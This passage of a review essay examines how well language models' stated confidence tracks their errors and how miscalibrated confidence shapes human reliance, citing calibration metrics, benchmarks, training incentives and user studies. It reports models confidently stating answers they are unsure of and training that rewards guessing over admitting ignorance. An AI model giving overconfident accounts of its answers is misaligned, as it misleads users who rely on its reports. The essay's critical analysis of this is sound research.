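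A language model's stated confidence may leave out information about its errors that can be measured in other ways. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reviews findings on small models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a percentage, these models give a near-maximum figure over 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than these percentages do. The paper also cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found one signal inside models that relates to calibration and another that relates to stated confidence. The two are at right angles in the model's internal representation, so a change in one need not show up in the other.

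Those results fit the small vision model whose internal signal detected errors well while its stated confidence did no better than chance. In both cases, the model contains information about its errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. But the same review cites a 2023 finding that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns discrimination and the second concerns calibration.

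### Faithful expression

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave a definition of wording that matches a model's internal uncertainty. They score each claim $A$ in a response on two scales from 0 to 1. Its decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the wording. Its confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the share of 20 further samples that don't contradict it. For a response with $n$ claims,

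$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\big|$$

If 18 of 20 sampled answers agree on one month, a flat "It's one month" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.9. "It might be one month" has a decisiveness of perhaps 0.5 and scores 0.6. Unnecessary hedges lower the score, as do missing ones.

Yona and colleagues tested versions of Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions. The models did not hedge when given an ordinary prompt, even on questions where their sampled answers disagreed with each other. When the prompt asked them to hedge if uncertain, some did, but their hedges matched the disagreement only weakly. Scores for this match, averaged evenly over all levels of confidence, ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

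Yona and colleagues compare these scores with a baseline of 0.5, which a model gets by always answering firmly. That baseline is too low. By the same formula, a model that worded every answer like a coin flip would score about 0.75, because confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1 is on average 0.25 away from the middle, and none of the models scored that high. Since hedging every answer equally can raise the average, the average can't show whether a model hedges more when its confidence is lower. The weak correlation is better evidence that these models didn't. *MetaFaith* (2025), which studies the same question, also computes a rank correlation between confidence and decisiveness, which a model can't raise by hedging every answer.

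A faithfully worded answer can still be wrong. If all 20 samples give the same mistaken notice period, a firm answer is faithful, but the tenant still moves out on the wrong date. Faithful wording helps her only to the extent that the samples disagree more when the model is more likely to be wrong.

### Measurements of stated confidence

Early results were mildly encouraging. As ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarize them, Kadavath and colleagues and Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence under suitable prompts. Tian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues then found that asking a model for a probability gave meaningful estimates even when researchers had no access to its internals. Xiong and colleagues also found that these estimates were often too high, though more capable models tended to do better.

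In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where they got 59% right, but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

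People show the same *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues favour the simple explanation that a harder test lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. A user should therefore discount "88%" more on a hard question than on an easy one, but she would need to know that the question is hard, which the confidence figure was supposed to help her judge.

To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues gave each model a person's sex and minimum age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model then stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the correct probability came from US life tables. The slope in the table below shows how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope near 1 means stated confidence hardly fell as the task got harder.

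| | Average stated confidence | Average chance of being right | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 80% | 53% | 0.267 | 1.00 |
| Six chat models | 67% | 53% | 0.150 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53% | 54% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| Five reasoning models | 54% | 54% | 0.037 | 0.17 |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better. However, this task is about human lifespans rather than the model's own mistakes. A model that can roughly reconstruct a life table can calculate the right probability even if it can't tell when it has misremembered a tenancy rule.

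ECE can't distinguish Assistant A from Assistant B, since both score 0. The *Brier score*, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use, can. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence $C_i$ and the outcome $Z_i$ (1 or 0):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - Z_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. Assistant A says 80% every time, so each of its 80 right answers adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and each of its 20 wrong ones adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$, for an average of 0.16. Assistant B's average is 0.126 because its stated confidence is also higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

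ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, on spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367.

These scores depend on both accuracy and the quality of the stated confidence, so they need a baseline. A model that is right a share $p$ of the time and always states $p$ gets a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by giving that figure every time. Its actual score of 0.103 was better, which means its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite scored worse than the 0.25 that any model would get by stating 50% every time, so its stated confidence was less useful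 than none.

Two of the study's conclusions look weaker by this standard. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that five models did worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%, which scores 0.1875. But a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its score of 0.24 is also worse than 0.1875. They also conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, yet it has the same score as Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places.

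A model's stated confidence was much less accurate in a test on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After they removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model gave these an average probability of 62% but solved 9 (10%). Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, whereas forecasting 10% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09.

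But the ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% confidence, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with the highest-ranked ones and ignore the percentages.

The experiment is a limited test of premise 2. The probabilities were forecasts made before any attempt, so they do not measure confidence in a finished answer. The model also chose the problems using its own forecasts, which favours problems whose chance of success it overestimates, so the gap may be larger than it would be on problems someone else chose. The AUROC is imprecise because it is based on nine successes, several of which shared a method of proof. Still, Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated a plausible way to simplify a problem as nearly a proof, an error that could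 easily occur elsewhere.

### Declining to answer

A model can also signal doubt by not answering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize a refusal. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Gemini gave a smaller percentage of wrong answers than Claude did.

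| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Right, out of those clearly right or wrong | 76% | 93% |

The last row is a predictive value, the figure that the security officer needed for her alarm. Claude Fable 5.1 can answer more questions, but Gemini 4 Carbon is more likely to be right when it does answer. Gemini 4 Carbon may just decline more readily, rather than being better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0, and these figures don't show how many of its declined questions Gemini 4 Carbon would have got right.

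Developers' own reports mention the problem, but in less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, says that testers found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. This can happen if a model knows more but declines to answer less often.

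The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. The two measures are whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Both measure accuracy, so they don't show whether Astra sounds less sure when it is wrong.

### How training changes the wording

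Some of the mismatch between models' stated confidence and their errors comes from their training text. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages. The prompts contained ten sample answers, half worded confidently and half not, and the researchers sorted the models' wording into weak, moderate and strong certainty.

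GPT-4o used strong wording in 42% of its English answers and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its answers had weak wording. Its accuracy varied far less, at 81% in English, 76% in Mandarin and 77% in Japanese. The wording mostly followed how speakers of each language tend to express certainty, as expected from the position paper's argument. GPT-4o was still slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but 11% of its strongly worded answers in English and 18% in Mandarin were wrong. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever the wording.

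Later stages of training can make the model's wording sound even more certain. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to write more like the preferred ones. Rathi and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that people prefer answers that sound certain. If two answers are equally accurate and raters choose the firmer one, training makes firm wording more likely without improving the answers.

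Automatic grading also encourages models to guess rather than admit ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so a model gets the best expected score by never saying "I don't know." Most benchmarks use this kind of scoring, and so does much of the training in which a program marks a model's answers right or wrong.

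Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering earns $p - 3(1-p)$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of being right. This is above 0 only when $p$ is above 75%. The user in the earlier example, who lost 4 minutes to an uncaught error and 1 minute to a check, has the same threshold. The net score in AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for an error, so its threshold is 50%. A model tuned to do well on that benchmark would still answer many questions that such a user would want it to leave unanswered.

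### Rewarding calibrated numbers

Penalizing errors trains a model when to answer, but not what confidence to state. To train stated confidence, developers can use a *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, which gives the best expected score for stating the true probability. If a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time and the model states confidence $q$, its average Brier score on those answers is $0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $q = 0.7$.

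| Stated confidence | Average Brier score | Average plain gap between confidence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is lowest when the model claims 70%. The last column shows the unsquared gap between stated confidence and outcome. A model trained to reduce that gap would learn to claim 100%, even though nearly a third of these answers are wrong.

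The Brier score is not enough as a reward on its own, because a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combine it with a point for being right:

$$\text{reward} = Z - (C - Z)^2$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the average reward is $p^2$. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* cites other work that uses rewards to train stated confidence, including a 2026 paper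 on how well different reward functions work and *LoVeC*, which deals with long-form answers.

Such training weakens the position paper's objection but doesn't remove it. A model trained on thousands of scored predictions has had a chance to learn how often it is right, as well as how people talk. But the reward can only teach the model to use differences it can already detect between its good and bad answers. Where it detects none, the best it can do is state its average accuracy each time, like Assistant A. The reward also applies only to the number, not to the prose around it, so a model could learn to write an accurate "60%" after a paragraph that still sounds certain.

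### Making the words as testable as a display

An engineer can test the robot's five labels because the same software produces them in the same way on every trip. A model's words meet that condition only if the developer fixes the model version, the prompt and the scale of phrases or numbers. Ulmer and colleagues found that how five commercial models used uncertainty phrases depended heavily on the conversation and the subject. Calibration errors reached 44%, and in some cases the models used confident phrases more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The success rate measured for "fairly sure" on medical questions may be a poor guide to the rate for the same phrase on tenancy law.

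The developer would then have to record outcomes on the kind of questions users ask and publish how often answers at each confidence level were right, which takes a lot of answers. In the study of conjectures, the model solved 3 of the 8 problems it rated between 80% and 89%. The usual 95% interval for the true rate then runs from about 14% to 69%. Even with 80 of 100 answers right at a level, the interval extends about eight points either way.

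With enough recorded outcomes, the developer could correct the confidence numbers before users see them. If answers marked "85%" are right only 40% of the time, users would see "40%" instead. This fixes calibration but doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. It would help with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, whose numbers were far too high but tended to be higher for correct answers. It could do little for a small model whose stated confidence is nearly always 100%.

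For those models, it may be better to take the estimate from another source, such as agreement among samples, and use words only to report it, as the robot's sentence did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried to get the same benefit without repeated sampling by training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in words how consistent its answers would be. The preregistered version failed, and the method worked only after a later change.

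Any published success rates would also apply only to the model they were measured on. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, so a user who had learned how far to trust the older models' stated confidence would have had to relearn this for the new one.

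## How miscalibrated confidence changes reliance

Suppose a new version of Assistant B gives the same 100 answers but inflates some of its confidence figures. It still labels 60 answers "95%", and 57 of those are right, but it now labels the other 40 "90%", although only 23 of them (57.5%) are right. A check still takes 1 minute and an uncaught error still wastes 4 minutes of the user's time, so she checks any answer labelled below 75%. No answer now falls below that threshold, so she checks nothing, misses all 20 errors and loses 80 minutes instead of 52.

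The AUROC stays at 0.78, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.13. If the user knew that this assistant is correct only 57.5% of the time when it states 90% confidence, she would recover the 28 minutes she lost.

An assistant can also be underconfident. Suppose it attaches "70%" to the 60 better answers and "57.5%" to the rest. The AUROC is again 0.78 and the ECE is 0.15, but every answer is below the threshold. The user checks all 100 and loses 100 minutes, more than with the inflated numbers. Which kind of miscalibration is worse depends on how much time an uncaught error wastes. The last column below is for a user who loses 9 minutes to each uncaught error and should therefore check any answer below about 89%.

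| Cue | Minutes lost if an error costs 4 | Minutes lost if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (95% / 57.5%) | 52 | 67 |
| Overconfident (95% / 90%) | 80 | 180 |
| Underconfident (70% / 57.5%) | 100 | 100 |
| No cue, but the user knows that 80% of answers are right | 80 | 100 |

A wrong cue is worse than no cue only if it changes what the user does. When an error loses her 4 minutes, she would accept everything without a cue, so the overconfident cue does no extra harm. When an error loses her 9 minutes, she would check everything without a cue, but the inflated numbers lead her to stop checking.

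The arithmetic assumes that users take the numbers at face value, which is also the third premise of the argument for transfer. How long the harm lasts depends on whether users notice when the numbers are wrong.

### Ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy the same. They recruited 252 people online, 126 for each of two experiments. Participants looked at photographs and decided whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Without help, people were right about 65% of the time. After a first guess, participants saw the AI's choice and its confidence, shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer.

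The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. Its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Its confidence on individual photographs varied by up to 15 points around the group's average. Participants practised on 10 photographs, filled in a questionnaire about the AI and then judged 30 more. In the first experiment, nobody told them which answers were right.

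Li and colleagues report how often participants switched to the AI's choice (adoption), how often they switched to a wrong choice (misuse), and how often they failed to switch to a correct one (disuse).

| AI's average confidence | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy over first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
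| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Ten points of overconfidence increased misuse, and ten points of underconfidence increased disuse. Both changes were statistically significant. Each error removed roughly two fifths of the benefit that participants got from the calibrated AI, and underconfidence did at least as much harm as overconfidence.

The disuse rates are less alarming than they look, because they must include photographs on which the participant had already picked the right city and had no reason to switch. Participants started out wrong on about 35% of photographs. If those with the calibrated AI had corrected only 27% of these, their accuracy would have risen by at most about 9 points, but it rose by 12.

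Every group saw confidence figures, so the results show that miscalibrated figures are worse than calibrated ones, but not that they are worse than none. Li and colleagues also matched the calibrated AI's confidence to its accuracy only on average, so its figures may have been no more informative than Assistant A's.

The questionnaire asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI answered correctly, slightly worse than random guessing among the three options. Most participants in both groups thought that the AI was well calibrated, and they trusted it as much as participants with the calibrated AI did. They probably had no good way to tell, since they could compare the AI only with their own guesses, a third of which were wrong.

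### Telling people that the number is wrong

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told each group before practice whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained what that meant. Participants also learned the right answer after each practice photograph and the AI's accuracy at the end of practice. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then correctly described its calibration. They had read the answer on a screen a few minutes earlier, which makes this result less impressive.

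The warning about overconfidence reduced adoption from 70% to 46% and misuse from 41% to 32%. But disuse rose from 73% to 80%, meaning participants also rejected more good advice. Their accuracy improved over their first guesses by 8.0 points with the warning and 7.2 points without it, but the difference was not significant.

Participants who learned that their AI was underconfident had good reason to rely on it more, but their adoption rate of 45% was not statistically significantly different from the 40% in the first experiment. They gained 7.0 points, compared with 12.5 for participants who were correctly told that their AI was well calibrated.

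In both miscalibrated groups, the information reduced trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its confidence figures, although the predictions were as accurate as before. On a seven-point scale, trust in the predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one. Li and colleagues suggest that people apply social rules to computers, so overconfidence can seem arrogant and underconfidence can seem like a lack of skill.

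The example in the warning may explain part of this. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one, so participants who took the example literally would have corrected too far. But this can't explain the underconfident group, because their example described an AI that claims 70% confidence and is right 90% of the time, which should have made them rely on it too much.

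### What readers believe about a language model's answers

Li and colleagues programmed their AI's answers in advance. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used text that language models had written. In that study, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old.

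Participants never saw the models' internal confidence. For exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues measured it as the token probability of the chosen letter. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| | AUROC of the model's internal confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
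| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The ordinary explanations gave readers little of the information the models had about their own errors. Readers' estimates were also much less calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and were mostly too high on the exam questions.

Some of this overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose similar numbers of questions at most levels of the models' internal confidence, and GPT-3.5 therefore answered only 55% of the exam questions correctly and PaLM 2 50%. Someone used to a model's normal accuracy would overestimate its accuracy on these questions.

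In a second experiment, the models rewrote their explanations to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whether or not the answer was right. For all three models, readers' estimates fell with each step down in confidence. So wording changes what people believe about an answer, much as the percentage did in the photograph task.

Length had a similar effect. Across the three models, readers gave higher estimates after a long explanation than after a short one (for GPT-3.5, medians of 115 and 34 words), and the lowest estimates when they saw only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Length is therefore an unintended confidence cue that carries no information. A developer who gets a model to hedge accurately could undo some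 of the benefit by letting it write more.

To test whether accurate wording would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those ratings, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. This is a simulation, since no participant saw well-matched wording throughout, and people who did might learn to give it more weight.

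Better estimates did not lead to better answers. Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions, and matched wording did not make those choices more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Zhang and colleagues found the same in the census task, where people also knew little that the machine did not. The tenant is better off in this respect because she can read her contract.

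The puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-4.1. When participants saw only the model's original messages and not the board, they rated how confident it sounded at 86 out of 100, but it had placed the right piece 36% of the time. Participants accepted 78% of its wrong placements and 79% of its correct ones, so the messages did not help them distinguish between the two.

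### Learning from experience

Overconfidence would be a temporary problem if people soon learned how often a system is right when it reports 90% confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, asked online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each worker made 40 predictions with help from a machine-learning model. Across groups, the researchers varied the confidence the model attached to its predictions, the accuracy they said it had, and the accuracy workers saw it achieve.

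Before workers had seen any results, the model's confidence accounted for roughly 11% of the variation in how likely they thought its predictions were to be right. It accounted for 0.5% or less of the variation in whether they followed the predictions, and neither effect on behaviour was statistically significant. Observed accuracy and stated accuracy each influenced what workers did more than confidence did. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) had also found that people's trust depends on both.

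The contrast between stated accuracy and confidence is weaker than it sounds, at least before workers had seen any results. In Rechkemmer and Yin's figures for that stage, each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in behaviour, though the effect of stated accuracy was statistically significant and that of confidence narrowly missed significance. Understanding a system's accuracy also doesn't guarantee that people will use the system well. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that analogies could make the accuracy figure easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance or results.

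The small effect on behaviour seems to conflict with the photograph task, where a ten-point difference in confidence changed adoption a great deal. One possible reason is that the speed-dating workers also saw an accuracy figure, while participants in the first photograph experiment saw only the AI's confidence. If so, the photograph task is closer to everyday chatbot use, because users rarely know how accurate a chatbot is on their kind of question.

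Rechkemmer and Yin also suspect that workers read too much into a short record. If a model gets 16 of 20 predictions right, its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tracked users' trust in a simulated AI from one answer to the next. Participants were given 60 invented questions whose answers nobody could know or look up. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and immediately learned the result.

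For one group, the AI's confidence figures worked the same way throughout. For another, the AI answered ten questions normally, gave five wrong answers in a row at 70–100% confidence, and then returned to normal for the last 45. Participants in this second group then bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group.

A third group instead saw five right answers given with 10–40% confidence, and their bets fell less. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that people forgive underconfidence more easily. That seems right about trust, but earnings fell almost as much. On later questions, participants earned an average of 4.2 cents per question if the AI had been underconfident and 4.0 if it had been overconfident, compared with 5.2 if it had been neither.

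Other groups saw between one and nine confidently wrong answers. Seeing one had no statistically significant effect on bets. Participants who saw nine earned 118 cents from the nineteenth question on, compared with 207 cents for those who saw none. Distrust also spread to other topics. When the AI was confidently wrong only about maths, for example, bets on trivia also fell, by about half as much as bets on maths.

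Dhuliawala and colleagues call the AI's normal behaviour calibrated, but it was not by the definition used here. Its confidence ranged from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Every answer above 55% was therefore right and every answer below 45% was wrong, which gives an ECE of about 0.27 and an AUROC of about 0.96. Participants had learned to use this nearly perfect ranking before it failed. Language models' stated confidence is seldom that informative, so their users may have less trust to lose.

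Some loss of trust was also reasonable. Over the whole game, a participant in the overconfident group would have seen about 14 right and 5 wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, a success rate of about 74%. But a correct bet won as much as an incorrect one lost, so anyone trying to earn as much as possible should still have bet the full 10 cents.

### When nobody reveals the answer

Participants in the betting game and in Li and Steyvers's falling-dots task learned every result within seconds. The tenant may find out months later that "one month" was wrong, or never find out if her landlord doesn't object.

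In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people judge a model when they can't see its results. They used speed-dating predictions again and began with 20 cases on which most people felt sure of their own answer. One model agreed with the majority on 40% of these cases, another on 70%, and a third on all of them. Agreement had a significant effect on how much participants relied on the model in the next 10 cases. In a separate experiment, they told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, and earlier agreement no longer affected their reliance.

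People can sensibly judge a model's accuracy by whether it agrees with them, but this misleads them when they make the same mistakes as the model. Lu and Yin deliberately included cases that most people got wrong with confidence. Agreement is also of little use to chatbot users, who mostly ask about things they don't already know.

Suppose a user keeps a careful tally of the answers that the overconfident Assistant B marks "90%", of which 57.5% are right. She would usually need about a dozen known outcomes to see that 90% is too high. If she learns the outcome of one answer in ten, and 40% of answers carry that figure, that takes about 300 questions. To detect a gap like the one in the photograph task, where stated confidence was 80% and 70% of answers were right, she would need more than 100 known outcomes, or over 1,000 questions. By then the developer may well have replaced the model,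 and few people keep a tally in the first place.

Underconfidence should also be easier to discover in ordinary use than overconfidence, provided that the user's checks are reliable. A user who sees only high numbers checks nothing, so she learns of an error only if it causes trouble later. With the underconfident assistant she checks everything and could soon notice that nearly all of the "70%" answers are right. It is less certain that she would then act on this, given how little the participants in the photograph task changed when told outright.

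There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Studies of trust under such uncertainty have generally used hypothetical or low-stakes situations, according to *Missing Pieces* (2024), a field study of gig drivers whose earnings were at stake.

### Too much doubt

A calibrated cue can also cause underreliance. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had students search X-ray images of baggage for forbidden items such as knives and guns, which 30% of the images contained. A simulated aid judged each image and displayed the result either as a binary alarm, which showed "Danger" or "Safe", or as a likelihood alarm, which could also show "Warning" or "Possible safe" when the aid was less certain. Students worked with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time and judged 100 images with each type of alarm.

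Zhou measured how well students told dangerous bags from safe ones with the sensitivity index of signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means someone does no better than chance, and higher values are better.

The 90% reliable aid had a $d'$ of 2.56 on its own. Students who used it with the binary alarm reached about 2.8. With the likelihood alarm they reached 1.87, so they would have done better if they had followed the aid every time. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two alarms did not differ significantly.

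This is odd, because the likelihood alarm gave students strictly more information. For the 90% aid, 100 images would on average divide like this:

| Message | Images with a forbidden item | Images without | Chance of an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Warning | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Possible safe | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Safe | 1 | 56 | 2% |

Anyone who treats "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe" is using the graded display as a binary alarm. Zhou's explanation is that the finer grades add little when the aid is nearly always right, while the ambiguous messages cause stress and confusion.

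Confusion about those messages can't be the whole explanation, because only 16 images in 100 carried one. If students had tossed a coin for each of the 16 and followed the aid on the rest, their $d'$ would have been about 2.4. They must also have rejected some of its confident judgments. Perhaps an aid that often expresses uncertainty seems less reliable in general, as the AI did in the photograph task once participants knew it was miscalibrated.

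The sample is too small for much confidence in any explanation. Zhou analysed 18 students, six at each level of reliability, so the striking result comes from six people. Zhou started with 21 students and explains only one of the three exclusions, a student who was less accurate than the aid. The same six students did well with the binary alarm, so they were probably not just poor at the task. The result needs a larger replication with professional screeners.

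In the puzzle experiment, hedges that followed the model's own uncertainty similarly made people's decisions slightly worse. A good decision here means accepting a correct placement or not accepting a wrong one. Given that 36% of placements were correct, people made good decisions about 56% of the time with precise descriptions and no hedges, and about 54% once these hedges were added.

### How far the lesson carries over

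The display research suggests that a wrong cue does harm because people follow it. The first half of the photograph task supports this for percentages. The rewritten explanations support it for a language model's words, at least in their effect on people's beliefs. Steyvers and colleagues did not show that the wording changed final answers, so the evidence that it changes reliance is less direct.

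The harm from miscalibrated confidence depends on how people treat a model that states no confidence. An inflated "90%" can't add much reliance for users as trusting as those in the puzzle experiment. It is more dangerous for someone who would otherwise have checked, like the user who loses 9 minutes to an error, and people with the most at stake are the most likely to check. Underconfidence mainly harms people who lose little from an error but take a long time to check.

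Operators who see the outcome of every trial have some chance of correcting for a bad cue, although even the bettors recovered slowly. Most users of an assistant don't have that chance, so the developer has to make the correction. The photograph task suggests that warning users works poorly, and that they would do better if the developer corrected the numbers before showing them.

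## Whether users read the wording as it is meant

Participants in the photograph task saw a percentage, but a chatbot's user often sees a phrase such as "fairly sure" and has to estimate from it how likely the answer is to be correct. Premise 4 of the argument for transfer is that this estimate is close to the probability the phrase is meant to convey.

### Alarms and aids that used words

Engineers gave machines such phrases long before language models existed. In the 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, people did a tracking task while checking a set of four numbers for a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using either a colour-coded alarm or a synthetic voice whose words changed with the likelihood. The researchers concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily increasing their attentional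 load.

An operator who hears the same few phrases often enough can learn how frequently each one accompanies a real signal, even if her first guess was wrong.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, told people what the confidence labels meant. On each of 200 missions, 131 students decided which of two uncrewed vehicles to send, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An automated aid recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the screen also described the aid as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that "highly" meant 90% and "somewhat" meant 60%. The aid's success rates matched those figures, each label appeared on half of the missions, and students found out after every mission whether the aid had been right.

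When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, students rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also accepted fewer of its right ones. They took longer to decide and reported a higher workload. Their sensitivity ($d'$), here a measure of how well they told right recommendations from wrong ones, did not differ significantly between the two labels. Over all the missions, students who saw the labels did not differ significantly from the 64 who did not see them in accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

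These students knew what the words meant, so misreading is an unlikely explanation. Premise 4 held, and the cue still did no measurable good.

### Why lower reliance may not help

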